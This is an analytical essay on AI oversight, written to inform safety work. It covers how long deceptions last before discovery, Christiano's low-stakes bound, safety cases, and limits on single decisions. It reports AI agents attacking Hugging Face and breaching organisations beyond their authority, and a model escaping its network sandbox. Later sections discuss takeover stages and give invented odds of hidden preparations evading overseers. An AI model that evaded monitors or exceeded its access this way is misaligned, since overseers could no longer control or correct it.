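Security researchers can measure how long some deceptions last from traffic records, without relying on victims' memories. A phishing page imitates a trusted website so that visitors will type in their passwords. In *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Adam Oest and colleagues monitored traffic to such pages for a year and counted 4.8 million victims who visited them. On average, 21 hours passed between a campaign's first victim and its last. Security organisations detected an attack about nine hours after the first victim's visit, and browser warnings became fully effective about seven hours after that. At least 7.42% of visitors gave away their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction.

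The 21-hour window is short, but it applies to a single campaign, not to phishing in general. When browsers block one page, criminals put up another, and the same sort of imitation fools new people the next day. Phishing has worked since the 1990s, even though almost everyone who uses a computer at work has been warned about it. The 21 hours measure how fast defenders can block a known kind of deception that affects large numbers of people, not how fast people learn to see through it.

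Attackers can exploit a software flaw for months before anyone discloses it publicly. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), searched records from 11 million computers for such attacks. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used this way. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to about two and a half years.

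After a flaw was made public, the number of attacks using it rose by a factor of up to 100,000, because other attackers learned about it before many people had updated their software.

These flaws fool machines rather than people, so they are only a rough parallel to deceiving an overseer. The records are more than a decade old, and current windows may be longer or shorter. The study could not include flaws that nobody had discovered, just as surveys about lies miss the lies that nobody has discovered.

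Phishing is probably discovered sooner than secret flaws partly because more people are in a position to notice it. A large phishing campaign reaches thousands, any of whom can report it, while hardly anyone has a reason to look for a secret flaw used against a few chosen targets. An advanced AI system might also have few overseers, though they would at least be looking.

This difference greatly affects how often at least one exploit is live. If one new exploit arrives each month, the earlier formula gives about 3% of the time when each lasts 21 hours, and practically all the time when each lasts 312 days.

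### AI incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 suggest how long it takes people to find out what AI systems have done. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

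| Incident | When it happened | What came later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 5 days from the start to disclosure, 9 days to OpenAI's finding |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI knew of it in August | At most 74 days until OpenAI knew |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | Three to four months from the first breach to disclosure |
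| UK AI Security Institute test | During the test | The maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code | None, because the attempt failed |

These delays measure different things. Organisations usually investigate before they publish, so Hugging Face and Anthropic may have known about the breaches well before they disclosed them. In the Hugging Face case, the later date is in some ways more important, because OpenAI was the organisation that could stop the agents. It established that the agents were its own four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

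None of the dates marks the end of the *learning lag*, which runs from a harmful act until the overseers, or the system, behave differently in response. After learning of a breach, the developer still has to change its tests or its models, and the change has to work.

Most of these cases involved unauthorised access, which doesn't require anyone to believe anything false, and the models had learned a great deal about people. The table is therefore better evidence about overseers than about the proposed design. A developer that takes weeks to notice what its agents are doing on somebody else's computers would have the same problem even if the agents had never learned any psychology.

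The maintainer is the only person in the table who prevented the harm instead of discovering it. Maintainers of open-source software decide whether to accept outsiders' code before it can do anything. One rejection cannot show how often such checks succeed, but this maintainer only had to decide whether to accept the code, which didn't require learning from an earlier deception or judging whether the author was honest.

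## How much harm fits in before the correction

Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its own agents had probably carried it out. A delay that would hardly matter for a system that sorts holiday photographs could allow serious harm from one that runs a chemical plant. Discovering a problem protects people only if the most harm that could happen before the discovery is small compared with what they stand to lose.

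Paul Christiano gave this condition a mathematical form in a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment. He wanted to study how to find a good training objective without worrying about rare, disastrous decisions, so he assumed there would be none. In this low-stakes setting, only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. When the system misbehaves, developers collect more data and retrain it, which changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Christiano treated catastrophes as a separate problem that he did not yet know how to formulate.

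### A bound on the damage

Christiano's system makes decisions one after another. Three quantities describe its situation:

- *ρ* (rho) is the most that one decision can cost. Compare the best and the worst output the system could produce at that moment, and suppose that it behaves perfectly ever afterwards. The difference in how well things then turn out, on average, is never more than *ρ*.
- *k* is the lag, counted in decisions. What happens after one decision can influence the system's behaviour only *k* decisions later.
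- *T* is the total number of decisions.

Because *ρ* is calculated assuming perfect behaviour afterwards, it includes all the damage that good behaviour cannot repair. A decision that quietly makes a disaster next year unavoidable therefore counts as hugely harmful today.

The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that did what its developers wanted throughout, within

O(*ρk*√*T*).

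In words, the total loss grows no faster than the loss from one decision, times the lag, times the square root of the number of decisions. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. A hundred times as many decisions raise the limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

The product *ρk* is the damage the system can do before it has learned anything from its first mistake. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only when *ρk* is small relative to the total value at stake. If *ρk* is everything people have, a shrinking average loss doesn't help them, because they may not be around long enough to benefit from it.

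The proof starts from an imaginary history in which every decision was right, then swaps in the system's real decisions one at a time. Each swap makes things worse by at most *ρ*, and the swaps together add up to the total loss. That total therefore depends on how much worse the system does at each decision than a well-behaved one. Mathematicians can bound it when the losses are convex, which means roughly that the graph of the system's error is shaped like a bowl, so every step downhill leads towards the bottom. The usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the system to reduce its error, then keeps the total within the bound.

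For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, Christiano relies on a heuristic argument. Training may well get stuck before it finds the best network, but this affects well-behaved and badly behaved networks alike. Any good alignment method also has to come with an explanation of why a well-behaved network is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one, and the argument depends on little else. Christiano thought the experiments he knew of fit this picture, and was prepared to change his mind if later evidence did not.

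The assumption that matters more for deception is the proof's assumption that developers can score each decision correctly once the system has made it. Christiano admits that they can't always, since some results take years to appear, and would settle for doing as well as a good system in expectation. But an exploit makes overseers give a bad decision a good score. Retraining on that score teaches the system to make such decisions again, just as the raters taught the robot to put its hand in front of the camera. So *k* has to cover the whole learning lag, which includes the time overseers need to see through the exploit as well as the time it takes to collect data and retrain.

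### Nine days at $10,000 a decision

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, each of which can cost at most $10,000. If overseers need nine days to discover and correct a fault, the system makes 9,000 decisions in the meantime, so the losses could reach *ρk* = $90 million. A loss that size would bankrupt a company worth $50 million, though a large bank could survive it.

Faster correction helps a great deal. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI can stop a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November 2026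 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

| Learning lag | Decisions in that time (*k*) | Most harm before correction (*ρk*) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 9,000 | $90 million |
| 1 day | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 hour | About 42 | About $420,000 |
| 35 seconds | 1 | $10,000 |

The bottom rows are optimistic because OpenAI's clocks start when a concern surfaces or somebody gives an order, not while an exploit is still working. In the last row, *k* is one, the minimum, because the system has to make a decision before anyone can learn from it.

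The lag also determines how soon Christiano's bound becomes informative. *T* decisions can do at most *ρT* harm, however badly the system behaves. The bound improves on that only when *k*√*T* is less than *T*, so *T* must exceed *k*². If the missing constant is one, a lag of nine days requires 81 million decisions, or about 222 years at 1,000 a day. A lag of one day requires less than three years, and a lag of one hour requires less than two days.

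One of the day's 1,000 decisions might instead carry unlimited authority, perhaps to release something that nobody can recall. The other 999 still cost at most $10,000 each, so the system looks harmless on average, but *ρ* is the cost of the worst decision, which is now a total loss. Overseers could cut their lag from nine days to 35 seconds, a factor of more than 20,000, and still lose everything to the first bad decision of this kind. The shorter lag would save them only the small losses, unless one of those made them suspicious before the catastrophic decision.

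A small *ρ* can also lead to trouble. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI is doing, the correction never comes, so *k* is effectively endless and things can still get worse piece by piece.

### What ignorance of people does to ρ and k

In these terms, the vigilance argument's first three premises amount to the claim that *k* is finite. This is useful because it would rule out Christiano's slow decline, in which nobody ever catches on. Premise 4 is the low-stakes assumption that *ρk* is small, and the argument offers no support for it.

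Leaving human models out of a system does not prove that it can do little harm before overseers correct it. *ρ* depends on what the system's outputs can set in motion. A system that knows nothing about people but operates a dam's floodgates can still flood the valley. The lag depends on how soon evidence reaches overseers and what they do with it, and in many cases the system's ignorance of people affects neither.

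A system's inability to predict people has indirect benefits, though. It may leave the system unable to revise a failing exploit, which could shorten *k*. It may also make the system worse at persuading people to give it more authority, which would keep *ρ* from growing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists such persuasion among the ways an AI adviser with no other powers could do harm.

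The largest benefit is probably that fewer bad outputs would get past overseers. Buhl and colleagues extend Christiano's bound to

O(*ρk*√*T* + *ρε′T*),

where *ε′* is the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong after training has done all it can. If that share is one in 1,000, the system in the example makes about one such mistake a day, which costs up to $3.65 million a year. This part of the loss doesn't fade with experience. In the invented transit example, taking away the model of the engineers improved something like *ε′*. But *ρ* multiplies both halves of the formula, so when one decision can cost everything, neither a small *ε′* nor a small *k* keeps the total small.

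### Systems that only draw plans

A defender of the vigilance argument can reasonably reply that a system without human models would prove theorems or design machines, and that nobody proposes putting it in charge of an army. A system that only hands its work to people has very little authority. If so, its narrow job makes the setting low-stakes, and premise 4 holds after all.

Buhl and colleagues work out a version of this in detail, although their system does include human models. An AI agent does research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper and reset the whole centre. To train the agent, two copies debate whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The paper has to pass several such debates before anyone uses it.

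The risk of an agent sabotaging the research depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. The estimate treats each of the agent's errors as the worst thing a hostile and highly competent system could have done. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. About one run in nine million would contain enough errors if sabotage took ten bad actions, compared with 63% of runs if it took only one.

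The design is safe only if no single action is enough to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues find this plausible for a slightly superhuman system under careful conditions, but they write that the low-stakes claim "probably will not hold" for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system is a harder test of the reply, because people build what it designs. *ρ* measures how things turn out after an output, regardless of who carries it out. If engineers approve a tunnel that later collapses, the collapse counts as harm from that design. Their checks reduce the harm from flaws they would find, but *ρ* depends on the worst possible output, which may have a flaw they would miss. To say that the system has no authority because people approve its work is to assume that it cannot fool them, which is the point in dispute.

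A single bad decision does more harm when people copy it quickly and its flaw appears late. Suppose a system designs a household fuse that works for two years and then stops protecting the circuit. Engineers test it for three months and approve it, and electricians fit it in 10,000 homes a week. By the time the first fuse fails, about a million homes have one.

Some design work is low-stakes. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight kinds of computation. It proposed a circuit, got a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the circuits improved on published ones by a factor of ten or more. A flawed circuit would mostly waste physicists' time. If the same loop were used to design control software for a power grid, *ρ* would be enormous,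 even though the task would require no more understanding of psychology.

Even a system that produced only mathematics could have a large *ρ*. Business Standard also reports that Anthropic's unreleased models contributed to a new algorithm relevant to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two important standards. If an algorithm broke a widely used encryption scheme, nobody could withdraw it once it was public.

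OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that later learning cannot correct them. It tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI deals with persuasion elsewhere. All three tracked capabilities depend mainly on technical knowledge, which a system without models of humans would still be allowed to have.

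A system may also be able to do much more than it is authorized to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and nobody had given them authority over another company's computers. A narrow design system may never have the skill to break out like that, but its developers would have to show this with more than a description of its job.

### Guarantees and reductions

Here, a *safety guarantee* is an argument showing, for a stated setting and on assumptions people can check, that the probability of a named harm is below a stated limit. A reduction in expected harm is weaker. It means only that the harm is less likely or smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the remaining risk may still be too high.

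Suppose a system makes one decision a day that could cause a catastrophe, and gets a bad one past its overseers once in 1,000 times. The chance of catastrophe within a year is about 31%. If removing its human models makes bad outputs 15 times less likely to pass, as in the invented transit example, the chance falls to 2.4%. That reduction is well worth having, but if the limit is one in a million, 2.4% is still about 24,000 times too high.

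Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The paper defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Engineers try to eliminate a hazard, and where they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe. Some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. In this scheme, leaving out human models makes harm less likely, and limiting what one decision can do makes it less severe.

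*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for claims that compare a system's risk with a baseline and for claims that the risk falls below an acceptance threshold. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that manipulation is harder without a good model of people is a comparison. The vigilance argument is that the system *cannot* deceive its overseers into catastrophe, which sets the threshold at zero.

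Hardly anyone who builds dangerous machinery promises zero risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has an interest in people accepting some risk, but safety engineers agree with him on this point.

Multiplying probability by severity is hard to apply to catastrophe, however. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, so 31% looks no worse than 2.4%. They think it would help to follow a principle from British safety regulation and reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. It's hard to see how this helps, since no effort is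 disproportionate to an infinite improvement. A limit on the probability alone avoids the multiplication, although somebody still has to choose and defend the limit.

Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that rest only on the developer having tested a finished system and found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, as well as because the test flights succeeded. The vigilance argument relies on evidence that comes even later than testing, after the system has already deceived people.

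Buhl and colleagues show what filling the gap would involve. One of the four main claims in their safety case is that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at its expected rate of error. The developer has to support that claim with evidence separate from any evidence that the system is honest. They consider the whole argument weak with current techniques. OpenAI is similarly cautious in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

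### Limiting what one decision can do

If a setting isn't low-stakes, people can try to make it so. Banks, stock exchanges and armed forces have had to lower the stakes of human decisions, and several of their methods would work equally well on a system that knows a lot about people.

The simplest safeguard is a payment delay, in which a bank holds a large transfer for a day before the money leaves. The customer can still be fooled into ordering the transfer, but the delay adds a day to *H*, the time until the harm is irreversible, so an exploit discovered within that day does no lasting damage. Holding all 1,000 daily decisions in the example for nine days would protect against any fault that people discover within nine days, but each decision would take effect nine days late. That would be no burden for a city planning a railway, but it would make a system that defends computers against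 attack useless.

A trading halt limits the total loss. When prices fall by more than a set amount, the exchange suspends trading so that people can find out what is going on. If the developers in the example stopped the system whenever it had lost $200,000 in a day, they could lose at most $1.8 million over nine days instead of $90 million. A cap on each decision wouldn't limit the total, because many small losses can add up to a large one. But a halt responds only to losses that somebody can see, such as a fall in public prices. It wouldn't catch a problem like thin cable behind plaster, which goes unnoticed until the socket smokes.

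Under a two-person rule, nobody can take a dangerous step alone. In the transit example, four of the 80 bad designs looked good to the engineers. If a second team were just as easy to fool, but its mistakes were independent of the first team's, it would pass each of those four with a one-in-20 chance, letting through about one bad design in every five batches. If the same designs fooled both teams, all four would still get through. The altered pictures that people saw for 63 milliseconds fooled most viewers in the same direction, so a second viewer who saw them equally briefly would have added little. The second person needs different evidence, such as a load test if the first inspected the plaster.

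OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run of its most advanced systems, and that any of them could veto the run, according to an IT之家 report (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). They would all read the same document, so if it conceals a flaw, all of them may miss it. Another part of the proposal depends less on anyone's judgement. An urgent alert would go to a person on call, and the system could pause the affected run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家 adds that the run should stop if nobody acknowledges the alert in time, so a sleeping overseer would delay the run rather than let it continue unchecked.

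Staged release means giving a system a little authority, waiting, and then giving it more. With the fuse, builders might fit 100 first, but they would need to wait more than two years before fitting more, because they would find nothing in a three-month trial.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how a model starts in sealed research environments, moves on to practical work by OpenAI's employees and only then reaches the public, with a safety review before each move. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got past the network barriers through a badly configured internet address system and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The model was still at the research stage, so no customers were relying on it. But research models were not supposed to have internet access, so a limit on what it could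 do had already failed. OpenAI says the earlier Hugging Face attack had also shown that developers should not rely on sealed environments alone.

These measures slow work and cost money. OpenAI says its reviews slow down releases. Help Net Security reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also said its September pause hurt it competitively, and called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

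Anthropic's waiting period shows how short a delay a company may be willing to accept. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer is so inadequate it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI systems are improving themselves, six more generations will separate the current models from dangerous ones. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add 12 weeks.

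How useful those days are depends on what people can discover in them. Fourteen days is longer than OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but much shorter than the average of 312 days that attackers exploited secret software flaws before anyone disclosed them.

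## Whether a brief deception can do lasting damage on a large scale

A delay gives people time to discover a deception, but discovering it helps only if they can still prevent the harm. Premise 4 of the vigilance argument is that they always can, because *H*, the time until the harm is irreversible, is always longer than *W*, the exploit's window.

People can live for decades with the results of something they believed for a minute, even though a lasting disaster seems to need a lasting lie. Someone who believes a death cap is edible just long enough to swallow it may need a liver transplant, even if they discover the mistake right after dinner.

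### Three deceptions

On 23 April 2013, somebody broke into the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. The message went out at 1:07 p.m. in Washington, according to KQED, and the agency announced at 1:12 that it was false (Associated Press, 2013). American share indexes lost about 1% within minutes, and Reuters put the loss for S&P 500 companies at $136.5 billion. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) gives a rougher figure of $180 billion for all American companies and says the correction restored it within seven minutes.

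The truth came out soon enough for the indexes to recover, because share prices can rise as easily as they fall. But individual sales were final, so an investor who sold at the bottom and bought back ten minutes later would have ended up with fewer shares.

Bank transfers are harder to reverse. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. He joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. According to the South China Morning Post, he then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week. The police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had found the video and audio they needed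 on YouTube. All the money was gone by the time anyone told the police.

According to Fortune (2024), the employee had been suspicious at first but put his suspicions aside. A video call would normally be a good way to check a strange message, but the fraudsters controlled both. The fraud came to light when he checked with head office, which the fraudsters did not control. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues that the better backstops against such fakes are institutional rather than digital. For example, a rule that staff must ring back on a known number before paying would work however good the fakes became.

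In February 2016, thieves broke into the computer systems of Bangladesh's central bank and tried to move $951 million out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to Reuters' *Bangladesh Seeks FBI's Help in Investigating Central Bank Heist* (2016). *Bangladesh*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that Bangladesh Bank halted $850 million of this. Four requests sent $81 million to a bank in Manila, and a fifth sent $20 million to Sri Lanka.

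The Sri Lankan bank returned its $20 million, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). The seizure order does not mean that the $81 million has been recovered. Philippine authorities recovered $15 million from a casino owner. The Daily Observer in Dhaka reports that $66.4 million was still missing after nearly a decade of police investigation.

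Bangladesh Bank blocked or recovered about 93% of what the thieves tried to take, a good result for its defences. But the loss of the other 7% shows that how long a deception lasts has little to do with how long its effects last. The forged requests had to pass as genuine only until the money moved. The bank still has not recovered that money, although everyone concerned has known for years that the requests were forged.

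### Four errors

People can act on a false belief even when nobody has lied to them. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an internal missile drill, and a warning officer did not realise it was a drill. The officer chose the template for a real alert and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. At 8:07 a.m. the agency told the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way.

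The agency knew of the mistake within two minutes, according to the official timeline in Jalopnik's *The Person Who Sent That Hawaii False Alarm*. By 8:10 it had told the US Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there was no missile. But the public didn't get an authoritative correction until 13 minutes had passed, when one appeared on social media, and the confusion lasted 38 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

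The computer's confirmation prompt was useless because it went to the one person who already believed the missile was real. The agency did not require a second warning officer to confirm an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

On 9 November 1979, a technician put a training tape into an operational computer, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains. American warning screens then showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

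New procedures kept training tapes out of the main system, which removed one cause of false alarms, but three more incidents followed in May and June 1980. According to the archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellite warning system indicated five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false. According to Physics Today, he did so because a real attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, he distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

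Petrov's main reason for doubting his alarm would not have helped the Americans in 1979, because the training tape simulated a full-scale attack, which is what he expected a real one to be. A separate set of instruments showed that the attack was not real.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as components linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found out where it came from. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* attributes this account to anonymous sources who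 spoke to CNN, one of whom said the report had "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* calls that potential war "World War III", which goes well beyond what the source said.

| Case | Deception or error | How long the false belief lasted | What it led to | What people stopped or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Deception | 5 minutes to the correction | About $136.5 billion off share values | Prices recovered within minutes |
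| Arup, 2024 | Deception | About a week | HK$200 million paid out | None of the 15 transfers before the money left |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Deception | Until the transfers went through | $101 million paid out | $850 million halted, $35 million returned |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | Error | 2 minutes in the agency, up to 38 among the public | Fear and confusion across the state | The agency withdrew the alert |
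| American alarm, 1979 | Error | 6 minutes | Nuclear forces on alert | Leaders decided against retaliation |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Error | Petrov doubted it throughout | No retaliation | Nothing to reverse |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Error | Until shortly before the planned boarding | Aircraft in the air, troops ready to board | Officials caught the error before boarding |

### What seven famous cases can prove

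In most of these cases, a false belief that lasted minutes or days moved large sums of money or many armed people. For the vigilance argument, the errors are closer parallels than the frauds. Arup's fraudsters exploited an employee's readiness to obey a boss and keep a secret, which a system without a model of humans could not have planned to do. The training tape involved no plan to deceive anyone. The chatbot had learned plenty about people, but it did not need that knowledge to make a mistake about a cargo.

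None of the seven was a catastrophe, and in most of them a further check worked before anyone did something irreversible. A defender of premise 4 can argue that we should expect this, because people put more checks in front of more dangerous acts. An Arup employee could pay out millions alone, but a technician with the wrong tape could not launch a missile. On this view, an exploit that could lead to catastrophe would have to get past so many people and instruments that one of them would detect it first.

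The cases offer only a little support for this. Counting the three incidents of 1980, they include five nuclear false alarms, none of which led to nuclear war. If each alarm had carried an independent 50% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war all five times would have been only 3%. If each had carried a 10% chance, it would have been 59%. The record is therefore good evidence that the safeguards kept the chance of war below 50% per alarm, but very weak evidence that they kept it acceptably low.

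These seven cases are also a biased sample because they were picked for being famous. Employees who hang up on a fake boss don't make the news, so the sample exaggerates how often brief deceptions succeed. It also leaves out deceptions that nobody discovered, and it could not include one that killed everybody. The cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

These cases show that a brief false belief can have a large effect or a lasting one. In none of them did a brief false belief have an irreversible effect on the scale of mass death, so Premise 4 has no recorded counterexample. The cases that came closest were those in which people had the least time.

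### Three minutes to decide

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, or less if a submarine launches it. After the military detects the launch, confirms that it is an attack and briefs the president, the president may have two or three minutes to decide whether to fire back, according to the Vox article *When it comes to nukes and AI*. Nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched.

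In 1979, it took six minutes to resolve the false alarm using satellite data. A check of that length fits into a missile's 30-minute flight if it happens early, but not into the last three minutes the president has to decide. The confusion in Hawaii lasted 38 minutes, which is longer than the whole flight.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes launch-on-warning, where a country fires before the incoming missiles land and decisions may take only minutes, from situations in which leaders have days or weeks to decide. Shanahan, a lieutenant general, worries that an adversary could use fake audio or video during a crisis to show leaders saying things they never said. He also expects people under extreme stress and time pressure to trust machines too much.

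Such fakes already exist. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, describes a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell his people to lay down their weapons. A 2023 fake convinced people that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. According to the NATO Association of Canada, an AI-made picture of an explosion at the Pentagon pushed the Dow Jones down by about 80 points in four minutes.

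A more dangerous moment came in May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers. AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert and fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields spread on social media. The Irregular Warfare Center writes that the clips spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. It also argues that they could do harm without being believed, because enough uncertainty can make caution feel like weakness.

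If that is right, premise 2 of the vigilance argument is also doubtful, because people who have learned that recordings can be fake may still act rashly when they can't tell whether a particular one is. But the centre's claim that the fakes could easily have led to a longer conflict is a judgement about something that did not happen, and neither country used a nuclear weapon.

In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought indirect use was almost certain. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already being integrated into nuclear systems. Shanahan also warned that chatbots used elsewhere in government could influence assessments that shape nuclear decisions, and he wanted staff to disclose when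 they had used one. About six months after that warning, the report on the Chinese ship reached military officials by much the same route, although it influenced a non-nuclear decision.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. This would be bad for both *H* and *W*, since leaders would have less time to decide and more to check. But Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could also improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. If it could settle in one minute what took six minutes in 1979, it would make a false alarm less dangerous.

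AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide on a launch, but that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines will make people more likely to start a war. This is a reason to worry less about machines launching missiles by themselves, but not about a brief deception, which works by getting a person to make the decision.

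So *H* could be a matter of minutes in at least one setting. Governments could lengthen it by giving up launch-on-warning, regardless of what information AI systems have about people.

### Where a takeover depends on fooling people

A false nuclear warning would cause a catastrophe through weapons that already exist. Many AI safety researchers worry more about AI systems taking control themselves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover with a covert phase, in which the AI hides its preparations, and an overt phase, in which it is strong enough to stop hiding.

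Dividing this further into gaining access, preparing, acting and keeping hold of what was gained is useful because people have to be wrong about different things at each stage. The Bangladesh theft went through all four. The thieves broke into the bank's computers. The accounts in Manila had been open for a year with just $500 in them. The thieves then sent the transfer requests, and afterward they had to keep the money out of reach.

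An AI may be able to gain access without fooling anyone. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) quotes a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, of systems intelligent enough to kill everyone if they are not aligned. The first has explicit permission to build a "nanosystem", or molecular-scale machinery. The second gets on to the internet without permission and pays somebody to put the ingredients together. The third hacks enough machines to build something smarter than itself. The fourth can treat people as "manipulable machinery" through any channel of communication, and the fifth can improve itself until it can do what the second or the fourth does.

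Only manipulation clearly requires a good model of people. Hacking requires defeating computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The person who mixes the ingredients must not learn what they do until the job is finished. The system with permission doesn't need to trick anyone to get access, because its developers gave it access in the mistaken belief that it was safe. This is also the most likely route for a system without models of people, since people would build such a system to use its designs. Their mistaken belief has to last until they have built one of those designs.

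A takeover is most likely to need to stay hidden for a long time during the preparation stage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose overseers have a 2% chance each day of noticing hidden preparations, and that a good model of humans would cut this to 0.2% by letting the system predict where the overseers would look.

| Length of preparation | Chance of staying hidden without a human model | Chance of staying hidden with one |
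|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 87% | 99% |
| 100 days | 13% | 82% |
| 1 year | Less than 0.1% | 48% |

A system that knows little about people would almost certainly fail to deceive its overseers for a year, and this is the case where the vigilance argument is strongest. Its ignorance would make little difference if the deception only had to last a week. The benefit of that ignorance therefore depends on how long the system's preparations take, and a system that works much faster than people might not need a year.

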